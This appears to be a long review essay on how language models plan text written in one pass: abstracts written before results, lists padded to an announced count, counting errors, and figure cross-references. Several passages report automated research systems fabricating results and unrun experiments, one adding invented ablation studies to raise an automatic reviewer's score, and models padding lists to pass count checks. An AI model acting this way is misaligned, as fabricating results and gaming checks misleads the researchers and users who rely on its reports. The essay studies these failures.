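Ustaomeroglu and colleagues measured foresight without a conventional probe. They trained a network to compress sets of internal states into a limited number of codes, and counted how often each code for the prompt (A) occurred with each code for a later token (B). From these counts they calculated the mutual information, which measures how much one code reduces uncertainty about the other:

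I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) · log [p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b))], added up over all pairs of codes

Researchers trained small models on two artificial tasks. In the first, the models continued sentences from an invented grammar, and the information their internal state shared with later text fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. In the second, the models read a shuffled list of connections and wrote a path from a start point to a goal, and the information about later steps stayed high. On short paths, the internal state after the prompt contained more about the second intermediate point than about the first, perhaps because the model worked backwards from the goal.

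Each path puzzle had two correct paths and one false path, with no intermediate points in common. When a model solved a short puzzle, its internal state before the answer shared 7.6 times as much information with the correct path it didn't write as with the false one. For longer puzzles, which the model solved only 60% of the time, the ratio was 1.45. The internal state may therefore still contain several possible continuations before the model writes the first token. If ordinary writing works similarly, a model about to write an abstract may contain information about several possible papers without having settled on one.

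### Why the results differ

Dong and colleagues conclude that models plan at least part of a response as soon as they have read the prompt, while Xu and colleagues conclude that models plan only a short way ahead. Much of this disagreement comes from what the two groups tried to predict. Picking one of four animals or estimating a length is much easier than recovering exact content. For example, *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found that, on general text, linear probes for the token eight places ahead did no better in three models than guesses based on how common each token is.

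How much the internal state reveals also depends on the type of text and on how the program picks tokens. Once a model has started to count digits one by one, much of what follows is predictable, whereas an essay can continue in many ways. Dong and colleagues always took the most probable token, so the prompt fully determined the response. With sampling, the response also depends on random draws that have not happened yet, and the internal state can contain at most the probabilities of different continuations. Even when given all the preceding text, the model in the ParaScopes experiments reproduced the paragraph's details only 79% of the time, so some of the detail missing at the paragraph break was probably not yet determined.

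Much of the apparent foresight may also come from the prompt. Xu and colleagues could predict the length of the reasoning well for digit counting, where it grows with the length of the sequence in the prompt. They predicted it poorly in a task where the length depended on a path the model had yet to find. The prompt may also explain part of Dong and colleagues' results, since a maths problem with many quantities usually needs many steps. Dong and colleagues compared their classification probes with random guessing, but a predictor that uses the prompt would be a stricter comparison.

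Jung and colleagues made this comparison for their stories by training predictors on another model's numerical summaries of the story so far, without access to the writing model's internal state. Probes on the internal state predicted the types of at least the next four events better than overall frequencies did, but they beat the text-based predictors only for the next event. Beyond that, a careful reader of the story might have predicted the events just as well.

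### Early computation or incidental usefulness

Information about later text can end up in the internal state in two ways. A model may compute something early because it will help later, even though it doesn't help with the next token, or it may compute something for the next token that also helps later. In the ecologist's abstract, information that the paper is about bees helps with almost every sentence, including the next one, while the 18% figure is of little use until the model has to write it.

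Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, called these explanations pre-caching and breadcrumbs, and devised a test to separate them. In ordinary training, the error at a token adjusts the computation at that token and at all the tokens before it. The computation at position i therefore learns to reduce

ℓᵢ + ℓᵢ₊₁ + … + ℓₙ

where ℓᵢ is the error in the prediction made at position i. Wu and colleagues also trained "myopic" models, in which the computation at position i learns to reduce only ℓᵢ. A myopic model can still use its earlier internal states, but nothing in its training rewards it for preparing them for later. If it performs much worse than an ordinary model, early computation must matter.

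One experiment used a task that required early computation. The model read a series of numbers and usually had to repeat the latest one, but sometimes had to add up the sines of the previous ten. A small model couldn't calculate ten sines at once, so it had to calculate each one as the number arrived, before it was clear whether the sum would be needed. When the sum was required 30% of the time, an ordinary model had an error of 0.003, while a myopic model, whose training gave it no incentive to compute anything for later use, had an error of 1.03. Always answering zero would have given an error of 1.26.

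The result was different on ordinary text, where a standard GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters had a loss of 3.28 nats per token, compared with 3.40 for a myopic model and 5.33 for one that couldn't use earlier tokens at all. The myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of earlier text, which suggests that the standard model computed most of the useful information to predict the next token. In a second set of models, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap between standard and myopic models grew with size.

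Later work on Gemma 2 also favours the view that features a model computes to predict the next token happen to help with later tokens too. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) compared features that help predict the next token with features that a model had learned because they help predict later ones. The next-token features contributed more to predictions up to five tokens ahead.

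None of these experiments settles the question for whole documents. Wu and colleagues trained on 64-token sequences, shorter than most abstracts, and current models are far larger. The path puzzles show that a model can learn to prepare later steps when its task requires it.

### What an opening can draw on

The evidence is strongest for the broad features of a document. Before writing the first sentence, a model may already have information about the subject, the approximate length and the kind of content that will follow. Much of this information comes from the prompt, and an opening can be accurate even if all of it does. A model can also anticipate these features just by computing what it needs for the next token, because information about the subject is useful there as well as in the rest of the paper.

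The result of a long calculation, such as an 18% that depends on thousands of rows, is mostly unavailable when the model starts writing. The digit-counting experiment suggests that even a fairly simple calculation can be too long for a model to work out internally before it writes the answer. Details of later paragraphs are also mostly unavailable at the start, and the exact number of items in a list the model hasn't written yet probably is too.

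Where such details are free choices, like the four reasons to keep bees, the model doesn't need to anticipate them.

A probe might help identify when a model has to write the body before the opening. Xu and colleagues used their answer probe to decide when Qwen3-32B could skip its reasoning. With a strict threshold, the model skipped it on 16% of the common-sense questions, 12% of the general-knowledge questions and none of the digit-counting problems. Average accuracy over all tasks fell by 0.03 percentage points. A writing system could use a similar check to decide when to leave a result out of the abstract until the body is finished. For now, the method works only with a fixed set of possible answers, and most abstracts report results that don't come from such a set.

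## Abstracts, introductions and executive summaries written before the body

The ecologist gives a model her bumblebee counts and asks for a short paper, which the model writes in one pass without hidden reasoning. These are her counts:

| Site | Narrow hedgerows | Wide hedgerows |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 50 |
| B | 50 | 58 |
| C | 60 | 69 |
| D (mown) | 50 | 47 |

At the three unmown sites, the wide hedgerows held 177 bumblebees and the narrow ones 150, a difference of 18%. Across all four sites, the totals are 224 and 200, a difference of 12%. The model writes its abstract before it has written out any of these sums, so it uses a plausible figure and states that "wide hedgerows held 24% more bumblebees across four sites". A current model would probably get such a small table right, but the same error can happen with a larger one.

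In the results section, the model may add up the counts correctly and report a difference of 12%. The results then contradict the abstract, and an attentive reader will notice. But the abstract also raises the probability that the model writes 248 instead of the correct total of 224, because 248 is exactly 24% more than 200. If it does, the results match the abstract, and only someone who adds up the ecologist's table will find the error. The model may even go on to explain in the discussion why the effect was so large.

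Comparing abstracts with bodies finds only some of the wrong abstracts, because a model can repeat an abstract's error in the body. If 30% of a model's abstracts contained a wrong figure and the model repeated it in the body two times out of three, 10% of the papers would have an abstract that contradicted the body, and 20% would have the same wrong figure in both. A more consistent model would produce fewer contradictions even if its abstracts were no more accurate.

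If the ecologist had supplied no counts, the model would have had to invent the figures whether it wrote the abstract first or last. Writing the abstract last might make such a paper more consistent, but not more accurate.

Executive summaries have a further problem because they usually recommend something. For example, a council might ask for a report on whether to pay farmers to widen their hedgerows. If the model recommends payment on the first page, before weighing the costs, it can make the rest of the report fit by giving the benefits three pages and the costs a paragraph. The summary would then match the body, and every figure might be correct.

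### Mismatches in articles written by people

People can correct an abstract until publication, but many published abstracts still don't match their articles. Pitkin, Branagan and Burmeister (1999), in *Accuracy of data in abstracts of published research articles*, checked 44 articles from each of six medical journals, including the *Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They called an abstract deficient if it contained data that differed from the article's or didn't appear in the article. The share of deficient abstracts ranged from 18% to 68%, depending on the journal.

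Li, Abbade and colleagues (2017), in *A scoping review of comparisons between abstracts and full reports*, collected 17 such studies, mostly from medicine. The level of inconsistency ranged from 4% to 78%, with a median of 39%. In the studies that counted major differences separately, such as a different main result or sample size, the median was 19%. These medians combine very different definitions. They also combine six studies that compared abstracts with the articles they belonged to and eleven that compared conference abstracts with articles published later. Some of the individual results are easier to interpret:

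| Abstracts | Compared with | Problem counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 in psychology journals | The same article | A claim that differs from the article or is missing from it | 13% |
| 243 in pharmacy journals | The same article | A wrong number | 25% |
| 40 in spine surgery journals | The same article | Data that differ or are missing, or an important negative result left out | 75% |
| Paediatrics conference | Later article | A different sample size | 59% |
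| Paediatrics conference | Later article | A different conclusion about whether the treatment works | 5% |
| Oncology conference | Later article | A different number of patients analysed | 78% |

The pharmacy figure matches the hedgerow example most closely. The spine surgery figure is high partly because it counts omissions, which can happen simply because an abstract is short. *Reporting quality of abstracts and inconsistencies with full text articles*, a study of 55 articles on children's orthopaedics, also found noticeable inconsistencies and suggests that journals relax their word limits.

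The studies don't record when authors wrote their abstracts, but those publishing in a journal had the finished article to check against. Reminding them to check may not be enough, since in one trial that Li and colleagues cite, instructing authors on how to keep the data in their abstracts accurate made no difference.

Some abstracts are slanted rather than careless. One of the 17 studies looked at clinical trials whose main result was not statistically significant and found that 58% of the abstracts spun their conclusions in the treatment's favour. Li and colleagues point out that comparing an abstract with its article won't reveal spin that appears in both. The same comparison would also miss the problem in the hedgerow paper with 248 bumblebees.

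Conference abstracts are the closest human parallel to a model that writes the abstract first. Researchers often submit them while a study is still running, and they are in print long before the full article appears. *Assessment of reporting quality of conference abstracts in sports injury prevention* reports major inconsistencies with the later article in about two thirds of cases, most often in the results and sample sizes. Longer delays also seem to make inconsistencies more likely. In an orthopaedics study that Li and colleagues reviewed, the odds of an inconsistency rose by 50% with each month between the conference and the article.

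Many differences between a conference abstract and the later article are innocent, since a study that recruits more patients after the conference should report a larger sample. Li and colleagues also mention that authors may change their outcomes or exclude patients to get a more favourable result. When new data come in, a researcher can let the article contradict the old abstract. A model writes the body with the abstract in view and no new data, so it may be more likely to make the body agree with a wrong abstract.

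### Introductions that models write last

In an introduction, the author has to explain why the question matters and how the study relates to earlier work. The linguist John Swales described this as three moves, each made up of smaller steps. The author establishes a territory, for example by reviewing earlier research, then establishes a niche, often by pointing out a gap in the research, and finally occupies the niche with the present study.

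*Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (Sadallah, Sheikh Asadi and van der Plas, 2026) used this scheme to compare the introductions of 76 published articles in applied linguistics with 608 that models wrote for the same articles. The models were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and two open-weight models, Gemma and Qwen. Each wrote every introduction twice, once from a basic prompt and once with Swales's definitions added. GPT-5.5 also labelled the steps in all the introductions, reaching 92% of trained human annotators' accuracy.

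| | People | Models (lowest and highest of the eight sets) |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of different steps, out of ten | 5.3 | 6.1–7.4 |
| Introductions that open by claiming the topic is important | 46% | 58–84% |
| Introductions that open with earlier research | 32% | 0–12% |
| Different sequences of moves in 76 introductions | 36 | 8–35 |

Human authors omitted at least one of Swales's three moves in 28% of their introductions, while the models nearly always made all three. Where an author had established no niche, stated no explicit gap or never claimed that the topic was important, 86% to 96% of the generated versions added the missing part. Human authors sometimes open with the present study, but none of the 608 generated introductions did. Adding Swales's definitions to the prompt made the generated introductions even more alike, even though the prompt allowed the moves in any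 order.

A person could recognise these patterns. A student who had read the definitions and a summary of the differences judged whether a human or Claude had written each of 120 introductions, 60 from each, and got 108 right. The student identified all 30 introductions that Claude had written with the definitions in its prompt.

The models that Sadallah and colleagues tested wrote formulaic introductions even though they were given the abstract, literature review, methods, results and discussion, along with details of the works the original authors had cited. The introductions were therefore not formulaic because the paper was still unwritten. An introduction written first could be more formulaic still, but the researchers didn't test this.

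They didn't check the introductions for factual errors either. But saying that the literature has a gap is a factual claim. If an author mentioned no gap because there wasn't one, a model that adds one has made it up, even with the whole paper in its context.

### What automated research systems have in view

An automated research system comes up with an idea, runs experiments on a computer and writes a paper about the results. Researchers have examined the errors of three such systems in some detail.

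Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, tested a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, using GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FARS*, describe their own system, which produced 166 papers on AI in 417 hours. The third system, Jr. AI Scientist, starts from a published paper, tries to improve on its method and writes up the result. Whether the order of writing could have caused an error depends on when a system writes its abstract and what it has access to at that point.

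| System | Order of writing | Available during writing |
|---|---|---|
| Sakana's AI Scientist | Not given by Beel and colleagues | Results of completed experiments |
| FARS | A plan that links each claim to its evidence, then one section at a time; the abstract's place is not stated | Proposal, experiment plan, results, related work |
| Jr. AI Scientist | Method section, outline, full draft with the abstract, new related-work section, then several rounds of revision | Summaries of results, code, the original paper, a proposal written before the experiments |

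All three systems finish their experiments before they write the paper, so they don't have to guess what the experiments will show.

Jr. AI Scientist's developers first had their system write the whole paper at once, as an earlier system called AI Scientist-v2 did, but this made the method section worse. They then switched to writing the paper in steps, starting with the method section. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* credits the step-by-step process with more consistent and accurate descriptions, but gives no figures for the improvement. The change also gave the method section its own step and added an outline, so the improvement may not have come from the order.

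Two parts of the system's prompts could still cause the problems that come from writing an abstract too early. The prompt for the full draft includes the original research proposal, with an abstract of about 250 words that a model wrote before any experiments were run. The prompt does warn that the proposal may not match the experiments. Another instruction tells the system not to change the paper's abstract significantly during revision, so the abstract could become outdated as the rest of the paper goes through three rounds of changes. The developers don't report whether this happened.

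### Errors in papers written by these systems

Beel and colleagues gave Sakana's system a program for recommending films and asked for research on saving energy. The system attempted twelve experiments, five of which failed because of coding errors, and wrote papers about the other seven. Four of the seven papers contained wrong or invented numbers, including performance figures and experimental settings. Four had structural faults such as missing figures, repeated sections or the placeholder "Conclusions Here" instead of a conclusion.

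Some of the mistakes came from the experiments themselves. In one experiment, the system's plan was to compare four settings, but it tested only one and didn't rerun the standard method. As a result, the new method looked better than the standard one, although by design it could not be. An abstract written last would have repeated this mistake.

Volunteer researchers checked the FARS papers more thoroughly, writing 282 reviews of 140 of the 166 papers with access to the code, logs and raw results. In 37 reviews (13.1%), they described contradictions among the abstract, body, tables and figures, and in 19 of these they also recorded a formal violation of research integrity. Tang and colleagues note that such contradictions sometimes come from mixing numbers from different runs of an experiment, which can happen whatever order the sections are written in.

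This 13.1% doesn't show that FARS writes better abstracts than the medical researchers in Pitkin's study. It is a share of reviews rather than papers, and it includes contradictions that don't involve the abstract. The FARS reviewers also had to look for eight kinds of problem across a whole paper, while Pitkin and colleagues checked only whether the data in each abstract matched the article.

Because the reviewers had access to code and logs, they also found errors that they would have missed by comparing only the abstract and body. In 21 reviews, they described results that were fabricated or that they couldn't trace to any record. In 22 reviews, they described methods that didn't exist or didn't match the code.

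Jr. AI Scientist's developers had it write six papers from each of three starting papers, picked the best of each six, and checked those three against the code and results. Two of the three described experiments that the system had never run, even though its instructions forbade this. The invented experiments were in supporting analyses, which a reader is less likely to check, rather than in the main results, where they would have been easy to spot.

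Feedback from an automatic reviewer made the problem worse. When the reviewer flagged a lack of ablation studies, which are experiments that remove one part of a method to see what it contributes, the system often added studies that had never taken place, and the reviewer then gave the paper a higher score. Giving the system clear, detailed summaries of the real results helped more than telling it not to invent any. Automatically converting results into finished tables also reduced copying errors.

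Writing an abstract first doesn't cause models to invent ablation studies, but the two problems may arise similarly. The reviewer asked for an experiment, and the model wrote text to satisfy the request. If a model writes an abstract that mentions "three further experiments", it then has to describe experiments for which it may have no results. If so, writing the abstract first will do more harm when the model readily invents results, and it makes little sense to attribute every error to either writing order or fabrication alone.

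### How much of the error comes from order

None of these studies varies only the order of writing, so deciding which faults come from the order takes judgement. Writing the introduction first can't explain the formulaic introductions, because the models wrote them last. Nothing in the reports suggests that a different order would have prevented the careless placeholder text or the fabricated experiments.

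Wrong numbers are harder to attribute to writing order. In all three systems the results existed before the writing began, so the right number was usually there to copy. Order could still matter if the abstract needed a further calculation, such as an average over several experiments, that the system only worked out later in the text. An effect of order is most likely to appear in contradictions between abstract and body. But published articles by people also contain many such contradictions, and mixing up experimental runs explains at least some of those in the FARS papers.

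The order of writing therefore probably accounts for a small part of the errors that these researchers found. That may not hold when someone uploads a spreadsheet and asks a model for an analysis with a summary at the top in a single reply, because the summary may depend on calculations that the model hasn't done yet.

In a direct test, researchers would give the same model the same data many times. The model would write the abstract first in half the runs and from the finished paper in the other half. The researchers would have to check all the abstracts against the data, not just against the papers. If 30% of the early abstracts and 12% of the late ones contained a wrong figure, writing the abstract first would account for 18 percentage points of the early abstracts' error rate. The researchers could also deliberately put a wrong figure into some abstracts and count how often the model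 changes the results to match.

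## Roadmap sentences, tables of contents and announced numbers of items

The ecologist might end her introduction with a roadmap: "Section 2 describes the sites, Section 3 gives the counts and Section 4 discusses mowing." Readers can check whether the paper has a Section 4, whereas they may disagree about whether its abstract gives a finding too much weight. A roadmap or table of contents fixes the number, names and order of the parts that follow, while a phrase such as "there are five reasons" fixes only the number.

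A short program can check whether the body of a text matches its roadmap sentence or table of contents. It collects the headings from the body, counts them, searches for each listed title and compares the order. Suppose the table of contents lists Sites, Counts, Mowing and Costs, but the body has only Sites, Mowing and Counts. The program finds three sections instead of four, one missing title and two titles in the wrong order. But it can't check whether five announced reasons are different from each other. It would count "bees pollinate crops" and "bees improve harvests" as two reasons, even though they largely overlap.

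### Planning, tracking and padding

A model that writes "there are five reasons to keep bees" can end up giving five reasons in several ways. One is to plan the reasons before writing the number. The number would then depend on the material, so a topic with three good reasons would get "three". If a researcher stopped the model after "five" and had it continue many times, much the same reasons should appear each time. Probes have found little sign that models have this much detail ready in advance.

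The model may instead have written "five" because lists of five are common, and then counted the reasons as it gave them. In that case the number determines only where the list stops. If the researcher changed "five" to "six", the model would write six reasons, and they would vary from one continuation to the next. If the model miscounted, the list would be one item too short or too long, probably more often in longer lists. A table of contents makes it easier to keep track, because the model can find the last heading it wrote and copy the next one.

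Finally, the model can stretch or merge its points to fit the announced number. If it has too few reasons, it can split one in two, repeat one in other words or add something that isn't a reason. If it has too many, it can combine two, such as honey and wax, in one item. The number is then correct, but the evidence of the adjustment is in late items that are thin or overlap with earlier ones, or in a last item that makes two points.

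A model can both keep track of how many items it announced and stretch its material to reach that number. For a list of reasons to keep bees, keeping track is usually enough, because the reasons rarely run out. Stretching becomes a problem when facts limit the number of items. For example, the model might announce four sites where wide hedgerows held more bumblebees when the ecologist's table lists only three.

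### When the items run out

Barali and Paudel (2026) studied this situation in *Padding to k*. They collected 558 real documents, such as emails, job advertisements and meeting transcripts, and established how many items of a certain kind each one contained. They then asked eight open-weight models to list the items, for example all the requests in an email. In some prompts, the description of the output format gave a minimum number of entries, but the models could still return fewer.

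When a document contained fewer items than the minimum of three or five, 55.4% of the lists had too many entries, compared with 34.5% when there was no minimum. The share of lists with exactly the minimum number of entries rose from 5.6% to 35.5%. When a document contained enough items, the minimum didn't make the lists longer.

In one example, an email contained one request, but at least three were required. Qwen3.5-9B listed the request, a remark that the accountants knew the answer would be a guess, and the sign-off "Thanks, Alan". Across all the models, about 63% of the extra entries were real text from the document but of the wrong kind, and most of the others were invented. Checking that every entry occurs in the document would miss about half of the extra entries.

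Checking the number of entries can even make things worse. When a list was too short, Barali and Paudel returned it to the model with the check's error message. Among the lists that Qwen3.5-9B had to redo, the share with too many entries rose from 10% to 69%. A padded list passes the check and hides that something is missing, which a short list would show.

Knowing about the shortfall didn't prevent padding either. When Qwen3.5-9B padded a list after hidden reasoning, that reasoning had mentioned the lack of items almost nine times out of ten. A line in the prompt allowing shorter lists removed the effect on average, but the models then missed more real items.

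Two earlier experiments that Barali and Paudel describe show similar effects. Ivgi and colleagues (2024) asked models to recall 25 facts when at most 10 existed, and the models listed correct facts, then invented ones, then repetitions. Yang (2026) told models how many errors a passage by an English learner contained. When the stated number rose from two below the true count to two above it, the number of errors reported by four GPT and Claude models rose 82% to 94% as much. The number reported by Gemini models barely changed.

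In all these experiments, the number came from the prompt. A model that announces its own number can choose one it can reach, and it may treat a user's number more like an instruction. Still, once the model has written "five reasons", that number is part of the text it continues from, just like a number in the prompt.

### Counts before the list and after it

Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *From Seeing to Reporting*, compared both orders directly. They gave models 50 computer-generated images, each with 121 to 200 small circles, triangles, squares, stars and pentagons. The models had to list every shape with its position and state how many there were of each type. One prompt asked for the counts first and the other for the list first. The researchers measured the error of the stated counts by adding up the differences for the five types:

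error = |stated circles − actual circles| + … + |stated pentagons − actual pentagons|

They calculated the list's error in the same way, using a program to count its entries. The table shows the average error per image for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. Sonnet often called a tilted square a "diamond", so the last column gives the error after correcting this.

| Model and order | Stated counts | List as written | List with "diamond" corrected |
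|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1, counts first | 10.84 | 2.64 | 2.64 |
| GPT-6.1, list first | 10.10 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, counts first | 35.02 | 7.80 | 5.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, list first | 18.52 | 5.42 | 0.42 |

The stated counts were still less accurate than the list when the list came first, which suggests that order was not the only problem. GPT-6.1's stated counts improved by only 7%. Sonnet's error fell by almost half but was still far larger than the error of its list. In one image with 173 shapes, GPT-6.1 listed every shape correctly and then stated counts that added up to 188. Over the 50 images, GPT-6.1 produced 20 perfect lists, 19 of them with wrong counts. Sonnet produced 39 perfect lists after the correction for diamonds, all with wrong counts.

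Sonnet's results are the better test of order because Sonnet wrote no hidden reasoning. Both models ran at their lowest reasoning setting, but GPT-6.1 still wrote some hidden reasoning in most of its responses, so it may have done some counting before the visible answer began, even when the counts came first.

The lists themselves were also better when they came first, with 39% less error for GPT-6.1 and 92% less for Sonnet after the correction. But the list-first prompt also included instructions to go through the image row by row and use specified names, so Shi and colleagues treat the improvement as an effect of the whole prompt, not of order alone. The improvement in Sonnet's stated counts can't be attributed to order alone either.

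A wrong count at the top had little effect on the list below it. When the researchers gave GPT-6.1 and Sonnet a count for these dense images, raising it by 100 would have lengthened the list by less than half an entry, so the models contradicted a wrong number instead of padding the list to match it. The effect was larger for photographs of two to ten objects, where raising the count by five added about one entry. Yang's result may differ partly because people can disagree about what counts as an error in English, while a shape is either in the image or not.

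A count can be more reliable than a list. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, also at its lowest reasoning setting, left out the type of most shapes in its long lists. When it gave the counts first, its list had an average error of 129, compared with 46 for the counts.

A program that compares the two numbers can prove that there is an error, but not where. If s is the stated total, l the length of the list and n the true number, then

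|s − l| ≤ |s − n| + |l − n|

If a stated total differs from the number of items listed, at least one of the two must be wrong by half the difference or more. For example, if the stated total is 188 and the list has 173 items, one of these numbers must be off by at least 8. Both can still be wrong when they agree. On aerial photographs and images of document pages, GPT-6.1 and Sonnet listed only 68% to 88% of the objects, and their stated counts were fairly close to the number they listed.

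The items in these experiments were objects in an image, so their number was fixed before the model wrote anything. A model that announces five reasons still has to invent them and can choose them to fit the number. Most such lists are also much shorter. On the photographs with an average of six objects, the stated counts were nearly as accurate as the lists that followed them.

### Miscounting a list that is already written

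The wrong totals that followed perfect lists suggest that counting itself is difficult for models. Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, asked seven open-weight models to count the items in lists of 3 to 15 words or strings. Accuracy ranged from 30% to 86% when the items were common English words.

The models made different kinds of mistakes with the same lists. Several Qwen models and the larger Gemma model often replaced an odd number with a nearby even one. In one comparison, a Qwen model counted every ten-item list correctly but only 5% of the eleven-item lists. OLMo's wrong answers were concentrated on a few mid-range numbers, and 99% of Llama's wrong answers were too low.

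When a model answered incorrectly, a probe could still recover the true count from its internal state in 85% to 96% of cases. The models had apparently counted correctly but failed to turn the result into the right answer. All seven models did better on random strings, which used about four times as many tokens per item in the longest lists, so splitting words into more tokens didn't explain the errors.

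Newer models count short lists much better. *The Position Curse* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters made almost no errors counting lists of up to 20 items, though the three solved examples in the prompts may have helped. The same models had trouble finding items by their position from the end. In lists of 20 letters, the 9-billion-parameter model identified the letter at a given position 84% of the time when counting from the start and 16% when counting from the end. A roadmap sentence about "the last two sections" may cause similar trouble, because the model has to work out which sections those will be.

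Models still have trouble counting the items in long lists. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, gave 205 models strings of identical items and measured how many items each could usually count exactly. The median was 50 and the highest was 627. Accuracy dropped sharply beyond a model's limit, and many wrong answers were round numbers or off by exactly 100. In 77 models that could run with or without hidden reasoning, turning it on did not change the median.

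Dai and Fan explain this by pointing out that a model can't link a note such as "30 so far" to a particular place among identical items. When a task had a running value they could write down, three of the models handled loads well beyond their counting limits. This suggests that numbering the items helps a model keep to an announced number. A model that has just finished a reason marked "4." can tell from the label that it has written four. The shapes in Shi and colleagues' lists had no numbers, and the models had to keep separate totals for five types.

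Some data formats require a correct count at the top. In TOON, a compact alternative to JSON, a table starts with a header such as "items[2]{id,value}", which gives the number of rows and the names of the columns. A JSON list has no such count and ends with a closing bracket, so a model can write one without knowing its length in advance.

In *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON*, Matveev (2026) tested 21 models on both formats. On the first attempt, 90.5% of simple user tables were correct in TOON and 94.8% in JSON. For invoices, the figures were 0% and 90%. *Are LLMs Ready for TOON?* (2026) also found that models made more structural errors in TOON than in JSON, XML or YAML. Neither result shows how many of the errors were wrong counts. A shared formatting problem is a more likely cause of the invoice failures than miscounting, because TOON is new to the models and all 21 failed on every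 invoice.

### Sections promised and sections written

For long documents, the closest measurements compare the number of chapters a user requests with the number the model writes. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on requests for texts with 5 to 500 chapters, repeating each request five times. When asked for a 100-chapter story, GPT-4o mini wrote an average of 7 chapters, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 2 every time. Another model rated the content at 87% and 89%, so a quality score alone wouldn't have shown how much was missing.

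A model that stops after two chapters out of a hundred probably does so because it has a strong tendency to end its response after a certain length, whatever the target number, and not because it has lost count. The kind of text matters too, since GPT-4o mini did much better when asked for 100 code functions, getting 85% of them right. Both models date from 2024, so their results are weak evidence of how many chapters current models would write.

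Researchers have rarely measured whether models follow a table of contents they wrote earlier in the same pass. In He and colleagues' experiments, the user specified the number of chapters, which doesn't test whether the chapters' titles and order match an earlier list. Some systems write the table of contents in a separate step instead. The textbook generator in *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026), for example, checks it before writing any sections.

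The evidence on counting suggests that current models will usually produce as many parts as they announce in a short list or a six-section paper, especially if they number them. When a model promises five reasons, a reader is therefore more likely to find a weak fifth reason than to find only four. The heading check would catch a missing section, but to find a padded one, someone has to read the text and judge whether each part adds anything.

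## Cross-references, figure numbers and citation order

The number in "Section 4 discusses mowing" depends on how many sections come before the one on mowing. The number in "See Figure 3" depends on the order of the figures, and a bracketed citation such as [7] needs a matching entry in a list at the end. People who write in LaTeX, a typesetting program common in mathematics, physics and computer science, refer to sections, figures and sources by name, and the program fills in the numbers.

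The ecologist puts the command `\label{fig:counts}` in the figure with her counts and writes "see Figure `\ref{fig:counts}`" in the introduction. On the first run, LaTeX reaches the introduction before the figure, so it prints two question marks instead of the number, according to a guide from Holy Cross, a US college. During this run, LaTeX also writes all the labels to an auxiliary file. On the second run, it reads that file and prints the right numbers.

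Suppose the finished paper has a map, the counts and a photograph of the mown field as Figures 1 to 3. The ecologist then adds a chart of the weather between the map and the counts and mentions it in the text.

| Name of the figure | Number in its caption | Number in the text after one run | After two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| fig:map | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| fig:weather (new) | 2 | ?? | 2 |
| fig:counts | 3 | 2 | 3 |
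| fig:mown | 4 | 3 | 4 |

After one run of LaTeX, the sentence about the counts still has its old figure number, which now belongs to the weather chart. According to a LaTeX manual distributed with the Debian operating system, LaTeX warns that labels may have changed and prints the old numbers until someone runs it again.

If the ecologist had typed the numbers by hand, she would have to correct every mention of two figures, starting with Figure 3. If she replaced every "Figure 2" with "Figure 3" first, and then every "Figure 3" with "Figure 4", all the mentions of both figures would read "Figure 4".

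### Names and numbers in a model's text

A model that writes LaTeX can use the same commands. Once it has written `\ref{fig:counts}` in the introduction, it has to include a figure with that label later, but it can copy the label from its context and put any number of figures in between.

When a model writes "see Figure 3" in plain text in the introduction to refer to a figure showing the counts, exactly two figures have to come before it. If the methods section then needs a map, a photograph and a weather chart, the counts become the fourth figure. The model can drop one of the other figures, give two figures the same number, number them out of order, or contradict the introduction by labelling the counts Figure 4.

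Many figure numbers are fairly easy for a model to get right. It can copy the number from the caption if the mention follows the figure, and it only has to add one to the last number used if the mention comes just before. The model is also often free to choose how many figures to include. References far ahead of their figures are more difficult, especially when the user has supplied a fixed set of images.

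### Broken and misleading references

LaTeX prevents the numbering mistakes that people make by hand, but it allows others.

| Mistake | What the reader sees | Does LaTeX warn? |
|---|---|---|
| A reference uses a name that no label has | Question marks | Yes |
| Two labels have the same name | A wrong number in some places | Yes |
| A label stands before the figure's caption | Usually the section's number instead of the figure's | No |
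| A reference uses the name of the wrong figure | A figure that doesn't show what the text describes | No |
| The writer types a number and the order later changes | The wrong figure, or none | No |

The third mistake survives any number of runs, according to The TeX FAQ's *LaTeX gets cross-references wrong*.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a benchmark in which researchers planted errors in real papers, includes two of these mistakes. In one paper, the researchers removed the last letter of `sec:conclusions` from a reference, so a question mark appears in the sentence that announces the conclusions. In another, they changed a reference so that it points to a figure that doesn't match the sentence's description. A program can find the first error in LaTeX's log, but finding the second requires looking at the figure.

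Systems that write papers already run the easier check, which looks for references that point to nothing. *Into the Unknown* (2026) reproduces the log of an AI agent that counted undefined references in its 24-page paper, found none and then declared the paper finished. The revision prompt in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) lists any figure references that match no image file. Neither paper reports how often such errors occur. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) reports that, of 20 machine-written papers, 16 had a figure inserted twice and 17 had captions turned into section headings. It attributes these errors to exporting the text, not to the order of writing.

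### A reference list that comes last

Some journals number sources in order of first appearance, so a model can count upwards as it writes without planning the numbers ahead. Other journals sort the list by author before numbering it. The first source cited in the text might then be [14], and a model writing plain text would have to know and sort all its sources before citing any of them.

The entries in the reference list are a problem in both systems. A reference list is the opposite of an abstract because it comes at the end of the paper, but much of the text depends on it. The ecologist collects her sources in a file before and while she writes, and BibTeX, a program that works with LaTeX, builds the list from that file. A model that writes from memory in one pass produces the text first and the sources afterwards.

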